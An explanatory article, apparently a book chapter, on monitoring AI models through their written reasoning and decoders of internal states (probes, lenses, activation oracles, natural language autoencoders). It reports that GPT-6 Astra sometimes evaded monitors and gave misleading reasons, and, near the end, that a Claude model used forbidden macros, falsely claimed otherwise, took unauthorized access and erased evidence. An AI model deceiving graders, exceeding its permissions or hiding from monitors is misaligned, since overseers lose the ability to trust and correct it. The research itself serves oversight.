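Researchers can infer little about how much useful work fits into one pass from its depth of several thousand elementary operations. They can measure this more directly by making a model answer without any written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this with mathematics competition problems. AISI measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for problems that the model gets right half the time. It was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. AISI warns that the figure for Astra may be too high, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

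OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and couldn't work through the problem in its answer or by calling another program. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a separate test with questions that take several steps, each of which depends on the one before. Astra did much better than Sol, though it was still bad at some of the examples chosen to be instructive.

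Oversight depends on how this compares with the difficulty of causing harm. Working out a plan that would take a person days is still far beyond the abilities these measurements cover. But paying $300 instead of $30 takes no planning, and a model could select the higher amount within a single pass.

### Reasoning in internal states

Some newer designs let a model reason for longer without writing text. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model feeds its last internal state straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token after each pass, and returns to ordinary text to answer. This removes the 17-bit limit and lets late layers pass their results back to early ones. The longest possible chain of operations is then the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of unwritten steps. In the 60-layer example above, 1,000 such steps would allow a chain of 4.92 million operations with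 no text to read along the way.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, run the same block of layers several times before they write each token. They still produce text, but they do more computation between tokens. Looping need not make a model unusually deep. Sheffield and colleagues point out that 60 layers used twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers. They worry that developers can easily add more loops, and that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

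It is sometimes unclear whether a design has removed a checkpoint. Google's DiffusionGemma produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over up to 48 rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model has 28.6 times the opaque serial depth of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't read what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can. It usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which reduces the larger figure to about a third. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that when memory stores internal states from one conversation to the next, the unread chain can keep growing with use, which makes its length even harder to bound.

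It may still be possible to monitor a model that doesn't reason in text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* compares versions of a small language model (about a billion weights) that reason in text, in internal states or not at all. The researchers added a hint to each question, a remark in which the user suggests the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. A monitor then had to detect this reliance using only the run with the hint.

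Probes on the internal states behind the answer were the most consistent monitors, whether the model reasoned in text or internally. On maths problems, monitors that read written reasoning could match them, because reliance on a hint often showed up as steps that didn't lead to the answer. The text was less useful on common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. The researchers also translated the internal reasoning into words and trained a monitor on the translations, which made up for the missing text on maths problems but not on common-sense questions. The task and the monitor's access to internal states mattered more than whether the model had reasoned in text.

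This helps an overseer who has access to the states and knows what to look for. The researchers had trained the models to rely on hints and trained the probes on labelled examples of that behaviour. Someone who reads a chain of thought can also notice a problem that nobody thought to look for, but a probe for reliance on hints detects only that reliance.

### GPT-6 Astra

These questions became practical in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of Astra. According to Kahn, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn also describes several other experts who worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the method and take it further.

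Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Sheffield and colleagues note that this could still be a considerable change. OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

OpenAI's tests in the system card show that Astra's written reasoning is much less useful to a monitor than that of earlier models. In these tests, Astra does a task and a second model answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The second model gets only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. With only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally did worse on Astra with everything, but it did better with only the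 actions and outputs.

Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, and sometimes writes nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote as much as Sol. In two tests, the gap remained because Astra gave seemingly independent reasons for an answer that something else had influenced.

OpenAI also tested models that had been told to avoid detection. Astra was better than Sol at controlling the content of its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitors. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. When the hidden task was a maths problem that Astra could solve only with written reasoning, a monitor that had access to everything always detected it. This fits the serial-depth argument, because the text still reveals the work that a model has to write out, although less work now has to be written out.

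The cause is uncertain. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't explain why Astra controls its reasoning better, and finds that this control increased along with the ability to work without writing. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important reason for the lower monitorability. Both claims could be true, since control over the text is only one part of monitorability. Outsiders would need more details of the architecture to judge, and Pachocki has promised to provide them.

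OpenAI released Astra anyway, because in its other tests the model was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI warns that if later models decline by a similar amount, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. One alternative it is investigating is monitoring internal states directly.

### What frequent checkpoints cost

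Kaplan and Jackson expected readable intermediate steps to make a system perform worse. The results for the small models in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* are more mixed. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before the researchers taught it to rely on hints. CODI and SIM-CoT are methods for training a model to reason in internal states.

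| How the model reasons | Maths problems | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| In text | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| In internal states (CODI) | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| In internal states (SIM-CoT) | 56.1 | 64.4 |

Written reasoning gave the best results in maths but the worst on common-sense questions, where the model did better with no reasoning. The clearer advantage of internal reasoning is that it can take less computing power. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to give up readable steps even if those steps do not reduce accuracy.

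OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, as it already did with internal use, and that this monitoring comes "with significant compute cost".

People read far more slowly than models write, so OpenAI's internal monitoring sorts what it finds by priority and pages the security team only for the most urgent cases. The system card reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious and about 7,400 (13.62%) as minor. A small team could study the 34 closely, but reviewing the 7,400 would take a great deal of work, and the remaining tasks would still go unread. A model may pass through a readable checkpoint at every token, but how often a person looks depends on what the monitor flags. More checkpoints won't help if the same input misleads the monitor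 at each one.

Outside overseers may see even less. AISI worked partly from summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

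## Reading a state with probes, projections and reconstructed images

An overseer who cannot rely on what a model writes can try to read its internal states directly. The simplest decoders turn a state into a label, a ranked list of words or a picture. A decoder can correctly identify information that the model does not use, and a decoder that works on one version of a model may fail on the next.

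### Linear probes

A probe predicts one chosen property from an internal state. Suppose the refund company wants to know whether its assistant has registered that an item is damaged. An engineer takes several thousand past claims, labels each item as damaged or undamaged, runs the claims through the assistant and records the state h at one layer. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w has one weight for each number in the state, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If h were just (2, 1), w were (1.5, −1) and b were −1, the sum would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probe would give a 73% probability of damage. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, while the assistant's own weights stay fixed.

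Alain and Bengio used the multi-class probe, softmax(Wh + b), which gives one probability per class. They attached probes to ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and trained each probe to predict the category from one layer. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers and to 31% after the last, rising only once, by one percentage point.

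Layers cannot add information about the photo, so the error must fall because the network rearranges the existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

A probe can also score well without showing that the network has learned anything. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, with all its weights still random, and the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at the later layers. They also warn that a probe with too many inputs can fit its training examples even when the labels are random, which would make its score meaningless. They reduced this risk by giving probes only some of the numbers in large layers, or averages of them.

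Researchers can use a control task to check how much of the success is due to the probe itself. They train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. For the refund assistant, an engineer might randomly assign "yes" or "no" to each product in the catalogue and train a probe to predict the label. If this probe does as well as the damage probe, the damage probe may just have learned which products customers usually complain about.

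### Whether the system uses what a probe finds

Even when a probe passes a control task, the system may not use the information that the probe reads. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto trained models to be easier to decode, but replacing the state that contained the readable content barely changed what the models did.

To find out whether a system uses some information, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the system on two inputs, copy part of the state from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. Suppose an engineer replaces the "damaged" part of a state with the same part from a run on an undamaged item. If the assistant then pays less, the payment depends on that part.

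*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) combines probing with intervention. It studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network is a transformer that treats each square of the board like a token. In positions where Leela finds a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This result alone doesn't show that Leela uses the information. But the paper also reports that changing the states on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice, and that some parts of the network carry information between the squares of later and earlier moves.

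*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this behavior varies greatly from one position to another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the tests of Jenner and colleagues to puzzles that Leela "forgets", and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. An overseer who correctly read the best line of play from Leela's states could therefore still predict the wrong move.

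### Projecting a state onto the vocabulary

Someone has to choose in advance which property a probe will detect. A language model already has a decoder that doesn't require this choice, because its last step computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final internal state by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U.

The logit lens applies this last step to a state from the middle of the network and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It needs no training. It works reasonably well in late layers, but the list is often meaningless in earlier layers because they represent information differently. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained so that the result matches the model's final output.

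Training against the final output has a drawback for oversight. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer when a model has to work something out silently. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. An overseer would learn more from seeing "spider" in the middle layers than from seeing "8" early.

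Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, propose a third method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change to the state would change the final states at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 samples of text, which gives a matrix J_ℓ. The reading is

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

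where norm rescales the state as the model does before its last step. If J_ℓ changes nothing, the formula is the logit lens. Because of the averaging, the lens shows which words a state tends to make the model write across many contexts, even if the model doesn't write them this time.

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The model wrote only 49. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings were mostly noise. The researchers do not know whether those layers contain no content that a model could put into words, or the lens fails to read it.

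### Which representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to ask which part of a model's state allows it to name a concept. They recorded the state for a concept, subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a combination of 16 lens directions, each corresponding to one token, and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6–7% of the variation.

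They then asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and name it, and replaced one part of the representation with the same part for another sport. When they replaced the first part, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the second, much larger part. So most of a model's representation of a concept contributes almost nothing to its ability to name that concept.

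The small part also matters for silent reasoning. In the question about the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked on 70% of 50 such questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Removing the ten strongest lens directions from each state, across many layers, reduced accuracy on this kind of question to nearly zero, but the model could still classify text and find answers in a passage.

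Even here, the same reading can relate to behaviour in different ways. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens in four different tasks. They then replaced it with "French". The model now named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell whether the passage contained a sentence in another language. An overseer who read "Spanish" in all four tasks would have been right each time, even though changing that part of the state affected only two of them.

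The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place. This requires tracking line length, but the lens showed no numbers until the researchers asked how long a line was.

The lens also covers at most 10% of the variation in a state and can identify only concepts that have a single token. Its output is a list of words without the relations between them. If the refund assistant's state produced "customer", "seller" and "dishonest", the overseer would not know whether the assistant had classed the customer or the seller as dishonest.

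Gurnee and colleagues still consider the lens useful for finding problems. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick" at the start of responses that looked normal. They do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring, since a well-practised harmful behaviour might become as automatic as breaking lines. Their results come from Claude models, but an outside explainer, *J-Space*, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

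### Reconstructing an image from a state

For a network that processes photographs, a picture may be easier to understand than a list of words. Alain and Bengio describe a method by Mahendran and Vedaldi that searches for an image that would produce a given state. It starts with an arbitrary image z, runs it through the network f up to the chosen layer, and gradually changes the pixels to minimise

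‖f(z) − h‖² + λR(z)

The first term measures how far the state for z is from the state h. The second, R, penalises unnatural-looking images, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ too sharply, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. For some tasks, the reconstructed images show that a surprising amount of detail is lost by the last layers.

Researchers call this inversion, but the original photo is usually only one of many images that match the state. R selects among them, so part of what looks natural in the result comes from R rather than the state. If a patch of rust is missing, the network may have discarded it, or R may have smoothed it away. If the rust does appear, the state preserves it, but the picture doesn't show whether the assistant treats it as damage or as the toothbrush's colour.

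### Using an output decoder on the middle layers

Inversion reconstructs the input, but an overseer may care more about the future states that a system works out before it acts. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to make such states visible in a small network for the Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that fixed rules update at each step. The network received a first grid and had to predict the grid a few steps later. An encoder turned the first grid into an internal state, a block of layers processed that state several times, and a decoder turned the result into a grid.

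The researchers trained the network only to predict the final grid and to reproduce the first one when it passed straight from the encoder to the decoder. They then decoded the states in between and counted a decoded grid as a match if at least 95% of its cells agreed with a true intermediate grid. On a scale where 1 means all intermediate grids matched, networks that predicted three steps ahead scored 0.99 on average, and those that predicted four steps ahead scored 0.93.

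The network's design had a large effect. Without the training to reproduce the first grid, the three-step score fell to 0.56, because little else pushed the middle states toward a format the decoder could read. It fell to 0.40 when each step had its own weights. This makes the method less promising for ordinary networks, whose layers do not share weights.

The researchers could also train the decoder to produce grids that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. In one setting, where the network had only two steps to predict three steps of the game, this raised the score from 0.15 to 0.71. But this training rewards grids that look real, even if they differ from the ones the network represents. Such errors can be caught in the Game of Life because the true grids can be calculated, but they could go unnoticed in a system whose intermediate states nobody knows.

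In a blog post, *Visualizing neural network planning* (2024), the same researchers point out that the Game of Life network does no planning because it has no moves to choose between. Its intermediate grids are just steps in a calculation. To look for planning, they studied an AlphaZero chess network. They trained a decoder to reproduce the current board from an early layer and the board after the chosen move from a late layer, then applied it to the layers in between.

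The decoded boards mostly resembled the current position with pieces added or removed, seemingly at random. Some layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently. The researchers write that either the network doesn't search through moves or their method missed the search. They suspect that networks plan in more abstract terms, such as attacking on the king's side, which a decoder that draws complete boards cannot show. Jenner and colleagues' results on Leela make it more plausible that the method missed a search, though Leela is a different network. An overseer should not treat an empty or garbled reading as evidence that a system has no plan.

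A decoder may also read a state well and still disagree with the system's output. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, studied language models that gradually turn random numbers into internal states for a whole text, then turn those states into words. In one such model, ELF, the last step is a large network that takes all the states together as input. Du and Ma replaced it with a linear map plus a constant, applied to each token's state separately. The map chose the same token as the full decoder 97.17% of the time in ELF and 95.74% of the time in a second model, AURORA.

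The remaining 3% in ELF contained disproportionately many rare words and numbers. In a refund decision, the number could be the only token that matters. Du and Ma also held some states fixed and altered the states around them. The simple map's readings of the fixed states could not change, but the full decoder chose a different token in about 1% to 2.5% of cases. The final output therefore depends on more than the state the overseer reads. Du and Ma add that the full decoder is only a standard for agreement, so a reading that matches it may still be false.

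### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without a person having to list them first. They approximate a state as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

in which each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the a's are zero. Training rewards sums that are close to h and use few directions. A person or a language model then looks at the texts for which a direction is strongest and gives it a label, such as "complaints about damaged goods". The overseer sees the labels of the few directions that are active.

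The dictionary can include things that have no single-word name, which the vocabulary lenses miss. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small share of the directions in such a dictionary lined up with their lens, and that the others mostly concerned grammar and other low-level processing. But the sum is only an approximation, and whatever it leaves out gets no label. The labels can also be wrong, because a direction may respond to texts that the labeller never saw. Dingeto cites tests by Huang and colleagues in which written explanations of single neurons had high error rates. Training a dictionary also takes a lot of compute.

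### Keeping decoders accurate as a model changes

Companies keep changing their models after they have built a decoder. Dingeto tested probes on small language models that were still in training, and the probes' accuracy fell close to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Probes also failed completely on a model of the same design that had started from different random weights.

The information was still there, but the models had come to represent it differently. To repair a probe, Dingeto ran about 7,000 inputs through both the old and the new model and fitted a matrix A and a constant vector c so that

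h_old ≈ A · h_new + c

The old probe then takes A · h_new + c as input instead of the new state. This requires no labels, only the two models' states for the same inputs, but the developer has to keep the old saved model. The repair restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, three with further training and six with a different starting point. Rotating the states without stretching them recovered only about half of the lost performance.

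Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found the same problem in two larger open models, with 2 and 7 billion weights. Duan trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse, then updated the models in twelve ways and measured how well each probe still ranked positive examples above negative ones (its AUC). Storing the weights with less precision, which saves memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

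Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes for refusals. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 failures on which Duan tested it. He recommends checking probes after every fine-tuning by default, and shows that developers can partly predict which ones will fail and check those first. Similarly, Du and Ma's simple readouts matched the full decoder on 97.2% of tokens in new texts from the original model, but on only 92.6% for a faster model that imitates it in fewer steps.

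Realignment helps only as long as the model still contains the information in readable form. Dingeto took the model trained to keep chosen words readable and trained it further without that requirement. At first, newly trained probes identified the right word out of 64 in 99% of cases. This fell to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000. Applying the requirement at every tenth step kept the figure at 89%. Each result comes from a single run on a small model, but they suggest that a developer who wants a model to stay readable has to keep training it for readability as long as it keeps learning.

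## Decoders that describe an internal state in sentences

A sentence can specify whether the refund assistant internally represents the customer or the seller as dishonest, while the labels "customer", "seller" and "dishonest" leave this unclear. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to take another model's internal state as input and describe it in words. These decoders can express far more than a probe or a set of labels. But they are also large neural networks, so an overseer can read their descriptions without seeing how the decoders produced them.

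To train such a decoder, researchers need a way to score what it writes. They can ask it questions whose answers they already know, or check whether a second model can rebuild the state from the description.

### Questions with known answers

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before its first layer. An engineer can replace one of these lists with a state from the middle of a network and ask the model about it. Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, did this with an unmodified copy of the model under study. They often failed because a state from a middle layer differs considerably from a model's normal input.

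Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained the copy to handle such input. They asked o1-preview, an OpenAI model, to write an instruction, a user's message and a reply that follows the instruction. One instruction might be to talk like a pirate, with the message "What color is the sky?" and the reply "It be blue, matey". o1-preview also wrote questions and answers about the conversation, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". They then ran the text through the model under study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and recorded its states at layer 15. They trained the copy on 16,732 examples to produce the answer from the states and the question.

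If the decoder always received the states for the instruction, it could learn to just copy the word "pirate". So in part of the data, it gets states only from the later text. These still contain traces of the instruction, because a transformer uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

The trained decoder could answer kinds of questions it had not seen in training, such as which sport an athlete plays, from the states for a phrase with the athlete's name. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes, though the probes were better at one of the six, the position an athlete plays (76% against 65%). In another test, a model had a hidden instruction to play a famous scientist. Pan and colleagues gave the decoder only the states from the user's messages, and it identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points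 more often than GPT-4 did after reading the whole conversation.

However, the correct answers in the training data describe the instruction, not the state. If Llama had ignored the instruction to talk like a pirate, training would still have rewarded the decoder for answering "like a pirate". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they risk teaching the decoder to make things up, because nobody knows the true content of the states.

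Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the same approach with about a million examples. They kept the data from Pan and colleagues and added yes-or-no questions from seven classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive. They also gave the decoder the states for up to 20 consecutive tokens and trained it to predict up to 20 tokens before or after them. Any text can provide these prediction examples, so nobody has to write answers for them. Training took only 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

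Researchers tested decoders called activation oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word but never used it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. On models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles were not trained on states from these altered models, so they had learned something more general than their training tasks.

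The oracles did less well on facts about invented people. Karvonen and colleagues trained several models on biographies of 100 fictional people and interviews with them. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The open models' oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time. They also often answered when they had little evidence, because their training had not taught them to express uncertainty.

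### Answers that do not come from the state

An oracle can give a correct answer without finding it in the state. *Building better activation oracles* describes one way this happens, called text inversion. The oracle works out the surrounding text from the state and then answers from that text, as anyone reading it could. For example, if an overseer asks whether the refund assistant suspects fraud, the oracle might recover that a customer has complained about a rusty toothbrush, and then answer with what most people would suspect in that situation.

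The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge, since it started as a copy of the model it reads. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a blog post by Arya Jakkli, describes a test that asked an oracle built from Qwen, a Chinese model, about topics that such models censor. The oracle answered more readily when it received no internal states. Its training as an oracle had apparently weakened its refusals, so its answers were poor evidence of what the states contained.

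Performance also varies with the task. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle could not reliably detect when a chain of thought covertly justified the answer a user wanted, and could not identify what confused a model about a logic puzzle with missing information. It did better on tasks closer to its training, such as detecting a small, deliberate change to an internal state before that change affected the text.

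More training does not necessarily help. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that fine-tuning an oracle on a concept could leave it unable to name that concept, even though the original oracle could still recover it from the same states. The failing oracles usually sounded confident. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made four changes to the training, including supplying states from more layers, which made oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

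### A short list of concepts between state and answer

One way to make an answer easier to check is to limit what the decoder can base it on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a small encoder between the state and the decoder. It converts each token's state a into

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

W_enc and b give a score to each of 32,768 concepts, and TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_emb turns the result into a′, a vector that the decoder can use. The decoder receives a′ and a question, but not the original state. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts useful for many questions.

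Huang and colleagues split passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each and ran the first two through the model under study. The encoder compressed the model's states for the middle piece, and the decoder had to predict the last piece from the compressed states. Nobody had chosen the concepts in advance, so an automatic procedure labelled each one afterwards, as with the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Finally, the researchers froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the model assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married.

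One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse. When a prompt disguised a harmful request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the request 50% of the time, while the other methods stayed below 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when it saw the full states instead of the 16 concepts, so the concepts had left out important information.

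In another test, the model received a secret hint containing the answer to a question such as "What is the 9,950th prime number?" When the researchers asked it directly whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoders revealed the hint much more often.

The list of concepts lets an overseer check a surprising answer. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, its refusals usually mentioned the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the decoder's answers cited legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts, which the researchers count as independent support. This support is fairly weak, because the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active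 in many harmless texts.

The evidence about an arithmetic mistake is better. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder's output included dates or times in about 30% of these cases. Concepts related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates, which shows that the model's answer depended on them.

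The decoder receives both the identity and the strength of each concept, so the strengths could carry extra information, as they do in concept bottleneck models. The concepts also became little easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens of training. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a blog post from the same project, suggests replacing the list of concepts with something more structured, such as logical formulas, or rewarding the system for how well a person can answer questions using its output.

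### Scoring a description by rebuilding the state

Question-answering decoders learn only from cases where somebody knows the right answer or a text supplies it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the decoders' core limitation. Nobody has a dataset that pairs internal states with true statements about what the model suspected or planned, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

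Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, needs no such answers. A verbalizer V takes a state h and writes a description z, and a reconstructor R then tries to rebuild the state from z alone. Both are language models that start as copies of the model under study. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description sampled from V(h)

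The researchers first scale every state to length 1. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average state h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The verbalizer receives the state in place of one token in a fixed prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the original state. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its last state into the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this conversion is necessary because a network that has read a description is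 in a different state from one that has read the original text.

Unmodified copies could not learn the task reliably, because the verbalizer wrote nonsense when given a state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the state at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the state, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

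The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and those with higher rewards become more likely. Suppose a state of the refund assistant is (0.6, 0.8), and the verbalizer writes two descriptions of it. The reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.7) from the first, which is about a rusty toothbrush, and (0.9, 0.4) from the second, which is about a change of address. The first has a squared error of 0.01 and the second 0.25, so training makes the first description more likely. Training also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output for each description closer to the true state. The FVE eventually reached 0.6 to 0.8.

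### Why the descriptions are readable

This objective does not require readable text. A string of random letters would earn the full reward if the reconstructor could turn it into the right state. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The descriptions stay readable because the verbalizer starts from readable summaries and is penalized for moving far from that starting point, but their writing quality still declined steadily during training. Training for reconstruction also led CycleGAN to hide photographs in its maps, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a private code in the verbalizer's descriptions.

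The verbalizer could also get a high reward by quoting the input. It occasionally does, but cannot quote everything because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

The warm start influences the content of the descriptions as well as their style. Claude wrote the summaries in response to a prompt to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text stopped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. A description may therefore sound like an account of a model's thoughts partly because Claude's summaries did.

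A good reconstruction does not guarantee a good description either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. The system's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good, and simple linear probes classified the same states better.

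### Finding the cause of a behaviour

Anthropic has used the method to investigate why early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such conversations the researchers examined, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model used it and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

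This suggested that the training data contained prompts translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language. The researchers later found such data. The example is convincing because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that people could check independently. It also shows an advantage over question-answering decoders, since it is hard to think of a question that would have led investigators to the user's supposed first language.

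To test whether a description matches something the model uses, researchers can edit it. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt states, Δ, gives a direction in which to push the real state:

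h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α controls the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the model mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, and shifting the model's state to match this edit made odd answers more common. Shifting the state in a random direction had less effect. This suggests the description captured something about the reward that influenced the choice of number. But the original behaviour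 depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The descriptions have also indicated possible attempts at deception. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used macros (short stored programs) in a task that forbade them, and added a line claiming that it had used none. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, though nothing the model wrote mentioned one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions another case, in which an early version of the model gained access rights it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

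### Suspicions that a model does not state

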